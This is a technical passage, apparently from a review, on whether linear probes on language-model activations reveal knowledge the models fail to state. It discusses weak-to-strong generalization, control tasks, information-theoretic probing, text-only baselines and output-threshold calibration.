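| Network under the student probe | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Probe on correct labels (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
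| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

The networks had never seen a class label, so the students could not have learned the task from human answers in their pretraining data, as language models might. The second network's student was more accurate than the first's, but its PGR was lower because the ceiling rose by more than the student's accuracy did. The better of two systems can therefore have the lower PGR.

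In these experiments the probe ceiling is a fair reference because the student and the ceiling are the same kind of classifier on the same features and differ only in their labels. The ceiling still depends on the number of labels (40,000 ImageNet images give about 40 for each of the 1,000 classes), but bad supervision causes any gap between the student's accuracy and the ceiling.

The amount lost depends on the kind of errors in the labels as well as their number. Burns and colleagues showed this with activations from a GPT-4-family model reading science questions. The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k entries of each activation vector, and the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it largely did, ending up little better than its supervisor. The researchers then trained the student on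 correct labels with some flipped at random, at the same error rate. The student could not predict these errors, so they mostly cancelled out, and it became substantially more accurate than its labels. The probe ceiling was the same in both cases, but the student came much closer to it when the errors were random.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a general account of when a student corrects its teacher. Suppose most examples the teacher gets wrong are close to many that it gets right, and the student tends to give similar examples the same answer. To copy one of the teacher's mistakes, the student must then also misclassify many of that example's correctly labelled neighbours. A student trained to match the teacher's labels as often as possible therefore does better by ignoring the mistake.

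Similarity depends on the student's representation. In their example, the teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label otherwise. A student given only which words occur can match the rule perfectly by detecting the same two words, and it then learns nothing about other reviews. A linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors, improves on the rule and performs reasonably well on reviews with neither word.

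Fine-tuned students can fail in the same way as the science-question probe. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so that the student could easily copy it, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. In a replication of weak-to-strong training, EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all but four datasets. On those four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all had AUROCs above 0.999, so there was almost nothing to recover.

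### Theory with fixed features

Much of the theory of weak-to-strong training assumes that the strong model's features stay fixed and that training only decides how to weight them. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove an especially striking result of this kind. They make four main assumptions:

- Each example is a very long vector of normally distributed features, with many more features than labelled examples.
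- The correct label depends on the sign of a single feature. This feature belongs to a small group that varies more than the rest, so learning favours the group.
- The supervisor uses a subset of the student's features, and its favoured group stands out less. The student can therefore imitate it perfectly.
- Both are linear classifiers that fit their training labels exactly. The supervisor has n correct labels, and the student has a much larger number of labels from the supervisor.

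As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy can approach 50%, which is no better than guessing. The student's accuracy then approaches either 50% or 100%, depending on how fast the number of weak labels grows relative to n. It approaches 100% when the student has enough weak labels to combine the very small amount of information each one carries about the correct answer.

Wu and Sahai also consider a strong model trained on the supervisor's n correct labels instead. In some of the settings where the weakly supervised student becomes perfect, this model's accuracy approaches 50%. So even though the concept in this theory is perfectly linear and the features are fixed, a probe trained on a few correct labels is useless as a ceiling for a student trained on many bad ones. The assumptions are highly idealised, and real probes are rarely at either extreme. Still, reports of a probe ceiling should include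 the number of labels used to train the probe, and preferably evidence that more labels would not raise the ceiling.

The same theory covers some fine-tuning as well. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output on input x with weights θ, and let training change the weights by a small amount δ. To a first approximation,

f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · δ,

where ∇f is the gradient, the list of how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. The right-hand side is linear in δ. Fine-tuning that barely moves the weights therefore behaves like training a linear classifier whose features are the entries of the gradient, which are called tangent features.

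This helps explain why fine-tuning can beat a probe. If the last layer computes w · h(x), the gradient with respect to w is h(x), the activation vector that a probe reads. The gradient with respect to the earlier weights supplies the remaining tangent features. A probe on the final activations uses only h(x), while fine-tuning uses all the tangent features, so fine-tuning can score higher even if the weights never move too far for the approximation to hold.

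Some evidence suggests that the approximation is often good enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, was fine-tuned with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical, with a penalty on moving away from the original weights. Without the penalty, the weights moved a distance of 0.96 and accuracy was 79.7%. A moderate penalty cut the distance to 0.40, and accuracy was 80.4%. Only the strongest penalty, which cut the distance to 0.28, clearly reduced accuracy, to 74.6%. Cheng and Lippl likewise found that language models fine-tuned on ordered lists with an exception made the kinds of mistakes that their fixed-feature theory predicts.

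### Theory with learned features

Fixed-feature theory cannot explain how training on weak labels made the right answers more linear in the final activations, because it assumes the activations never change. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a small network whose features do change. The network is trained to learn a score that is the sum of several parts, one for each task, and each part depends on the input only through a single direction. Pretraining has given the strong model a low-dimensional subspace that contains the direction for each task, but not the direction itself for the task being trained. The weak model is specialised for that task, and its units already point very nearly in the right direction.

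Training then proceeds in small steps. In each one, the strong model produces an input, which almost always lies in the subspace for the task. The weak model scores it, a fixed formula transforms the score, and the strong model adjusts its units. Awano and Suzuki prove that a substantial share of the relevant units turn towards the correct direction. The number of steps this takes grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and hardly depends on the dimension of the full input. The units for other tasks keep their directions if those tasks have enough units of their own.

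They checked the result in a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128. After 10,000 steps, the relevant units that started in a favourable position had an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. They also trained the same network directly on correct scores, and its units had still not converged after 20 million steps. Meanwhile, units for a related task had drifted towards the new one, which damaged what the network had already learned. But the direct training drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and did not transform the scores. These differences account for the worse outcome, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

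The theory suggests how a probe could underestimate a model that training later improves. Before training, a linear readout of the relevant units can only combine the directions in which they happen to point. After training, many of them point in the right direction, so the same kind of readout has much better features to combine. Awano and Suzuki describe this as eliciting latent knowledge, but the model started with only a region in which to search for the right direction. Whether that region should count towards K is partly a matter of definition. If it does, a probe on the untrained model can fall well short of K. If it doesn't, the weak supervisor supplied part of the answer, and the student improved partly by learning.

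The proof covers the directions of the units but not the accuracy of the final score, because Awano and Suzuki do not analyse the training of the output layer. It requires normally distributed inputs and a score that stays the same when the sign of the relevant feature is reversed. The student's alignment also cannot become much more precise than the weak model's errors allow. In this theory, the student surpasses its supervisor by learning the new task while keeping its other abilities, not by correcting the supervisor's mistakes on that task.

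### Frozen activations and fine-tuning in newer experiments

Fine-tuning is not always more accurate than a classifier fitted to frozen activations. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares fine-tuning with classifiers that an LLM helped to write. A formula fits them to the activations of a frozen encoder, a language model that reads text but does not generate it. With 512 labels, these classifiers were on average 0.56 points more accurate than full fine-tuning over 11 datasets, and 0.35 points more accurate than LoRA. With 2,048 labels, over 10 datasets, the advantages were 0.34 and 0.42 points. These were the datasets used to develop the method. In two comparisons with LoRA on only six datasets each, the classifiers were again more accurate on average, but the results varied too much to establish that they were no worse than LoRA.

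These classifiers show that a frozen model can hold nearly everything fine-tuning would bring out, at least when labels are scarce. But they are more elaborate than a logistic regression on one layer, so they don't show that a simple probe would recover as much. One of the stronger probes in the same paper reads the top 12 layers under 16 prompts, which gives 192 views of each text, and fits a logistic regression to a compressed version of them all. A probe that reads only the final activations under one prompt, like the one in the GPT-4 experiment, uses far less information.

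In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) ask whether a probe can predict what fine-tuning will achieve. They took 70 relations that language models know, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned all the weights of a model on some of the places, teaching it to answer "crab" for Paris, and tested it on places it hadn't been trained on, such as Munich. They never told the model what the words stood for, so to get Munich right it had to use the fact that Munich and Paris are on the same continent.

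Before fine-tuning, they had trained a linear probe to read the original answer, Europe, from the model's activations at the name of the place. In each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on a relation predicted how well the fine-tuned model did on the unseen places, with correlations across relations between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's own accuracy at stating the original fact was a weaker predictor. The correlations with the probe were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after adjusting for that accuracy, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the names occur in pretraining text.

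The fine-tuned model's mistakes also appeared more often among the probe's top answers than among the original model's. If the fine-tuned model answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, Mehri and Schütze translated this back to Asia and looked for Asia in both sets of answers. So when training failed to generalise, it tended to fail where the probe did, even on facts that the model could state.

A correlation doesn't show whether the probe is more or less accurate than the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't establish a ceiling. The probe also clearly misses some knowledge in this experiment, since some relations that models recall well are hard to read linearly from the activation at the name. This is consistent with the proof for frozen models, because the model gives its answer at a later token, after more computation. The probe also used only a 16-number summary of each activation vector.

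The arbitrary labels may explain why fine-tuning stayed so close to the probe's accuracy here but exceeded it in the GPT-4 experiment. A model learning to judge whether an answer is correct can use everything it already does to produce correct answers, whereas a model learning to say "crab" has to connect what it represents to a new output, which is easiest when the information is already linear. If so, probe accuracy is most informative about training when the required answers are new to the model, and may understate what training can elicit when the model already has most of the computation needed to give them.

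## Can a probe score higher than the model's own knowledge warrants?

A probe can also score above K, because it learns from correct labels. Suppose that the false statements in a test often contain words such as "always" and "never". A language model's activations record which words are in its input, and a probe with enough labels can learn that these words go with false statements. It then gets questions right by a rule that the model may never have used to judge whether a statement is true.

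### What the wording gives away

In an invented test of 1,000 true-or-false questions, the model answers 65% correctly and a linear probe 80%, so G is 15 points. A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same correct labels that reads only the words of the question. Comparing it with the probe shows how much of the gap requires the model's activations. If the baseline scores 75%, wording and labels are enough for 10 of the 15 points, and only the other 5 demonstrably come from the activations.

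This doesn't mean that the model has only 5 points of latent knowledge. The baseline shows what the probe could have done with the wording, but the probe may have done something else. Here are two ways to score 80% on a test where the wording points to the right answer for 750 questions and to the wrong one for 250:

| Probe | Correct where wording helps | Correct where wording misleads | Total correct |
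|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the wording | 720 of 750 (96%) | 80 of 250 (32%) | 800 |
| Ignores the wording | 600 of 750 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 800 |

The wording probably accounts for most of the first probe's score and none of the second's. Experimenters should therefore report both the baseline's accuracy and the probe's accuracy on the questions the baseline gets wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli use a related baseline that uses only surface features of the answer.

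### Labels that only the probe can learn

The worry that a probe has learned the task for itself is older than the interest in latent knowledge. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied it using ELMo, an early language model, and part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

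Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
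| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to use linear probes, but even the linear probe memorised enough to reach 71.2% on the random tags.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on a version of the network with untrained weights. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied much more on word identity in the untrained network. Accuracy alone, at 96.6% on the second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results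 depend on skill as well as materials.

Control tasks don't carry over directly to questions of truth. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. If no test question appears in training, a probe that memorises a random label for each training question will still score at chance on the test, so the control task is uninformative. A useful control has to attach labels to something that appears in both training and test questions.

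*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which leaves only the position to learn. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same method would suit truth probes if the experimenter shuffled labels among questions that share a topic, a format or a verbal cue.

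### Why a better probe can't find too much information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too good. Let T be the label and R the activation vector. The information that R contains about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of R. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly. But any probe q assigns probabilities to the labels, and its average loss, H_q(T | R), is never smaller than H(T | R). Therefore

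H(T) − H_q(T | R) ≤ I(T; R).

A better probe raises the left-hand side towards the true value but never past it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex. On this view, the representation encoding the property and the probe learning the task are the same thing, so it makes no sense to ask which has happened.

This answers the question for information but not for knowledge. Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if a network gives every sentence a different vector, its activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself. The text of a factual question determines the right answer, so by this measure the activations of any network that gives each question a different vector contain all the answers, even if the network's weights are random.

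One probe can therefore both understate the information present and overstate the model's knowledge. If K is 70% in the invented test, the probe's 80% overstates what the model knows by 10 points. It also understates the information in the activations by 20 points, because they contain enough for 100%.

Pimentel and colleagues do want baselines. They define the gain as the information in a word's vector in context minus the information in a vector for the word alone. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT, a language model that reads the whole sentence, reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, which supplies one vector per word, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's gain was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT improved on fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits.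 The true gain cannot be negative, but the estimate was because the probes learned from limited data. Any difference between a probe and a baseline includes the estimation errors of both.

They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although learning a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate what the probe itself has learned. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a random tagging task, even though another test had suggested that the probe learned little itself. The choice between the two methods may matter less in practice than the dispute implies. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that selectivity and information gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe, apart from irrelevant terms, and that the two give closely matching results.

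### Usable information

An intercepted message in a strong cipher contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a definition that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader can use. Each rule f assigns a probability f[x](y) to an outcome y after seeing x. Then

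H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can achieve,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the reader sees nothing and must give the same prediction every time. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is the quantity that a linear probe estimates.

Suppose true and false are equally common in the invented test, so the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.72 bits, so it extracts 0.28 bits of usable information. The text-only baseline, at 75%, extracts 0.19 bits, which is 0.09 fewer. A related quantity, which *Data Checklist* (2024) calls conditional V-information, makes this kind of subtraction precise. It measures how much an input adds for a reader who already has some other attribute,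 such as the wording.

Processing can increase usable information, though it can't increase mutual information. Decrypting a message, for example, adds nothing to its contents but lets more people read them. The model's own layers have the same effect when they rearrange information in the way Alain and Bengio described, so usable information approximates knowledge better than mutual information does.

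It still measures what the best rule in V could predict, and the probe needs correct labels to find that rule. The model's later layers may use a different rule, so Belinkov's objection that the model may not use what the probe finds still applies. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the models' task, but probes could still learn to predict it from their activations. A model's activations may likewise contain a clue about the right answer simply because the clue was in the text.

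### Thousands of labels against a few examples

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained the student to imitate a probe on the teacher's activations instead of the teacher's answers. They argue that the activations often hold a correct answer that the teacher fails to express. Their main teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with five worked examples before each question.

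| Test | Teacher's answers (%) | Linear probe (%) | Probe with a hidden layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 44.7 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 89.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 71.4 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

On algebra, G is 5.9 points for the linear probe. Brown and Russell say that this would be impossible if the correct answer could not be recovered from the activations, because the probe has no other input. They are right, but by Pimentel and colleagues' argument the answer can be recovered from the activations of any network that keeps the questions distinct, so the result doesn't show that the teacher had computed the answers. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled algebra questions, with 100,352 numbers per question from all 28 layers of the teacher, while the teacher had five examples.

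Brown and Russell also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the text of the algebra questions with correct labels. It reached 29.3%, where guessing among five options gives 20%. Simple cues in the wording can't explain a score of 50.6%, so the teacher's activations clearly helped. But the disputed part is the last 5.9 points, and DeBERTa is too weak to provide much evidence about those. The probe may have corrected errors the teacher made in turning its conclusion into an answer letter, as Brown and Russell believe. It may also have learned from the labels which kinds of option tend to be right. Fine-tuning the teacher raised its accuracy to 52.3%, but that training also used correct labels, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

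Text-only baselines did much better in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model's activations show what a request requires before the model starts to reply. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. Linear probes learned the labels from 1,600 requests. The models themselves got a prompt with the label definitions and four examples. The text-only baselines were two classifiers based on words and word fragments and one based on E5, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors. The table gives the share of 920 test requests with all three labels correct.

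| Model | Own answers (%) | Best text-only baseline (%) | Probe (%) | Gap G (points) | Probe minus baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7 | 86.0 | 92.5 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 86.0 | 94.8 | 25.3 | 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54.4 | 86.0 | 92.5 | 38.2 | 6.5 |

A classifier that counts words and word fragments beat every model's own answers by at least 16 points. That covers 65% to 83% of the gap between the probes and the models' answers, depending on the model. Much of the gap may therefore come from the 1,600 labels, from which the probes and baselines learned where Choo and colleagues draw the boundaries between their categories. For example, "Find a hotel" doesn't count as changing the world, even if the user means to book one. The prompt stated this rule but included only four examples, which give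 a model little practice with a new classification scheme.

The probes captured something that the baselines missed. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 more requests whose wording suggests a wrong label. One says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On these requests the probes scored 58% to 62%, and the baselines 36% to 39%. The probes' lead over the best baseline was 19 to 24 points, up from 6 to 9 on the ordinary requests. The probes' accuracy also fell by at least 30 points, so they probably relied on wording too, though the new requests may just be harder. Choo and colleagues tested the models' own answers only on the ordinary requests, so the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' is unknown for the misleading ones.

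### Events after the training data ended

If the gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers measures unexpressed knowledge, it should shrink on questions about things the model never read. *LUMOS* makes a version of this test possible. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, so one can check whether a fact was in it.

The paper's headline comparison is unsuitable for the purpose. On questions about entities that appear only once in the training text, it sets a probe score of 84% against an accuracy of 54%. The 84% is the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers, and it isn't the share of questions that the probe gets right. The paper also has a second probe, a small classifier that scores each of the four options and picks the highest. Its accuracy can be compared with the model's:

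| Questions | Model size | Model's answers (%) | Probe's choice (%) | Gap G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities seen once in training | 7B | 53.6 | 75.7 | +22.1 |
| | 13B | 60.9 | 77.5 | +16.5 |
| | 32B | 68.2 | 79.4 | +11.1 |
| Current events after the cutoff | 7B | 47.5 | 67.1 | +19.6 |
| | 13B | 52.6 | 74.8 | +22.3 |
| | 32B | 60.5 | 75.0 | +14.4 |

The gap is about as large for events after March 25, 2025, when the models were already complete, as for facts in their training text. In the two larger models, it is wider for the later events. The models can't have stored reports of those events, so a 20-point gap doesn't by itself indicate that a model stored a fact it failed to state.

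The models' accuracy is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so some of these questions must be answerable from older knowledge or from the plausibility of the options. The probe may have extracted more of that general knowledge, which would be real elicitation. It may also have learned how the wrong options differ in style from the right ones. A text-only baseline would help separate these explanations, but *LUMOS* doesn't include one. The model's accuracy is also averaged over eleven answers, ten of them sampled with some randomness, which may make the gap look larger in every row.

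Stricter question selection gives mixed results. *LUMOS* removed every question that any of the three models could answer even once in eleven attempts without seeing the options. On the remaining current-events questions, the gaps were 20.0, 12.2 and 15.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. On a second set of news questions, from RealTime QA, they were 0.7, −10.3 and −3.0 points.

### Probes that detect recall

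A probe for truth may instead detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by having Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They divided the wrong completions into two groups. Some came from a strong association with the subject, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. Others had little to do with the subject, as when a model names a plausible city for a person it knows nothing about.

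To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its predicted next words changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers. Llama produced 3,506 correct completions, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Methods that detect errors from Llama's internal states or its confidence separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROCs were only about 0.48 to 0.69. When trained to decline to answer, the model learned to refuse on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether the result is true.

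Such a probe's overall score depends heavily on the mix of errors. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a probe that only detects recall would look like a good truth probe on this test. It would look much worse on a test of tempting falsehoods.

Question difficulty can have the same effect. Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects by how many people view their Wikipedia pages. Llama's completions were correct for 5% of the least popular subjects and 52% of the most popular. A probe could therefore predict correctness fairly well from the subject's popularity, without information about the particular answer.

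Detecting a probable error is also different from knowing the right answer, except on yes-or-no questions, where one can reverse an answer that is probably wrong. On a question with many possible answers, a probe may detect that the model is guessing when neither the probe nor the model can identify the right answer. A high AUROC for detecting errors is then evidence that the model's activations indicate when it doesn't know the answer, and this AUROC shouldn't count towards K.

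### Fewer labels, new questions and interventions

One way to narrow this doubt is to train the probe on few labels, so that it has less opportunity to learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400 made probes for parts of speech more selective, because the real tags took fewer examples to learn than the random ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) builds this idea into its definition of information as what an observer can extract after seeing a limited amount of data.

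A good score from few labels is evidence that the information was already in a form the probe could easily use, but that information may be a cue such as "always", which is also easy to learn, rather than knowledge of the answer. Choosing only the sign of Mallen and colleagues' random probes sometimes gave a respectable score. Fewer labels also make the probe less accurate. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the training data for a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, accuracy on the real task fell significantly as well. Using fewer labels may therefore replace an overestimate of K with an underestimate.

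Testing on new types of question rules out cues found only in the training questions. Choo and colleagues drew 400 of their 920 test requests from five subject areas that their domain-based training set had excluded, and another 200 from different benchmarks. Success on such questions makes it less likely that the probe memorised a topic or a template. But the probe can still use any cue common to the old and new questions, and such cues may arise when one language model writes both sets. Deliberately misleading questions are a stronger check because they contain a known cue that points to the wrong answer, but they can only test for cues that the experimenter has thought of.

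Causal interventions address Belinkov's objection by testing whether the model uses what the probe reads. The experimenter adds a multiple c of the probe's direction w to the activation vector h and observes whether the model's answer changes. At the final layer the result follows directly from the formula for the answer margin, m = u · h. The intervention changes the margin by

c (u · w).

If the two directions overlap at all, a large enough c of the right sign will flip the answer, whether or not w tracks the truth. Changing the answer therefore shows that w influences the output, but the experimenter also needs to check that modest changes are enough and that other directions with similar overlap have less effect. The calculation is more complicated at earlier layers, but the same checks apply.

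If u · w is zero, the intervention has no effect on the answer. When the probe is used to look for latent knowledge, this result is ambiguous. The probe may have found a stray cue that the model doesn't use, or a right answer that the model has computed but doesn't state, and that further training could bring into use. For most other purposes, the lack of effect would be a reason to dismiss the probe.

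## How much of the gap disappears when the model's output probabilities are read?

The model answers YES whenever the answer margin m is above zero, whether it is 0.1 or 9, so the answer contains much less information than the scores behind it. If true statements reliably get higher margins than false ones, anyone who can read the output probabilities can tell them apart without looking at the activations. In that case, a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may have found only information that is already in the output probabilities.

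Villuri and colleagues traced most of a large gap in a small model to a misplaced threshold. By contrast, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that probes ranked answers much better than any output score they tried.

### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues tested models on 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out in 20 subject areas. A model read the premises and a conclusion, then answered in one word whether the conclusion followed. Each of the 600 arguments appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with a conclusion that a single edit, usually a negation, had made invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right 50.0% of the time. It also answered YES every time when the prompt listed the two options in the other order.

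The margins were informative all the same. They ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, but every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues replaced the usual rule, which answers YES if m > 0, with

answer YES if m > τ.

They chose τ on 29 of the 30 argument patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on every pattern. They fitted and tested the probe the same way.

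| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 50.0 | |
| Answer margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0 | 31.0 |
| Linear probe | 89.8 | 8.8 |

The raw gap between the probe and the model's output is 39.8 points. A misplaced threshold accounts for 31.0 of them, or 78%, and only the other 8.8 require access to the activations. Fitting the threshold used the same labels as training the probe, but one parameter can capture very little about a task. Setting τ to the median margin also gave 81.0% accuracy, and this requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

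Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, the ranking of the questions stayed largely the same, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe. Moving the threshold can't explain that result, because the best threshold on the original margins gives only about 81%.

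The probe succeeded partly by detecting whether a conclusion was plausible on its own. A probe on activations from prompts without the premises had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. The margin may also reflect plausibility, so these figures don't show how much of the remaining 8.8 points comes from logic.

### What remains in larger models

The remainder shrank in larger models of the same family:

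| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice between YES and NO, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin with a fitted threshold, accuracy (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin, AUROC (from unrounded values) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

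The 4B and 8B models already had their thresholds in about the right place, so fitting one changed little. Of the 8B model's 1,200 free-form replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. Comparing the model's scores for the two words recovered the lost accuracy without fitting a threshold. A probe-output gap based on the free-form replies would have counted failures to follow the answer format as unexpressed knowledge.

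At 4B the probe's accuracy was 95.0%, 2.3 points higher than the margin's accuracy with a fitted threshold. The AUROC differences at 4B and 8B are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. A margin with an AUROC of 0.98 leaves almost no room for a larger difference in the probe's favor. The task was easy for the larger models, which alone might explain why the remaining gap shrank.

A test of grammar supports this suspicion. In "Ann persuaded Ben to leave", Ben is the one to leave, but in "Ann promised Ben to leave", Ann is. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tests whether models can identify who does what in sentences of both kinds. Qwen3-14B scored 95.8% on paraphrases of the first kind but only 58.3% on paraphrases of the second, while a probe scored 100% on both. The gap was therefore 4.2 points on one construction and 41.7 on a closely related one.

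In one comparison in that paper, reading the output scores recovered half of the gap between the model's answers and the probe. Answers corrected for the order of the options were right 50.0% of the time, scores taken directly from the output layer 66.7%, and the probe 83.3%.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance:

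| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Read or change the activations |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None that a linear probe can supply |

A model can have more than one of these problems. The 0.6B model's verdicts on logic were mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's higher AUROC suggests that some information was also concealed. "Absent" means only that a linear probe doesn't find the information. Further training may bring out a concealed answer even without direct access to the activations.

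The researchers checked the method on a task where the wording of the candidate answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model is asked whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position was the endpoint of another route with the same number of moves. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again output YES every time.

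On routes of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. Villuri and colleagues diagnose knowledge of these routes as absent, and take this as evidence that their method doesn't produce false gaps where the model has computed nothing. On routes of two or three moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. These shorter routes are evidence against their broader conclusion that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. The margin was 0.087 above chance and the probe was 0.204 above, so the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over chance.

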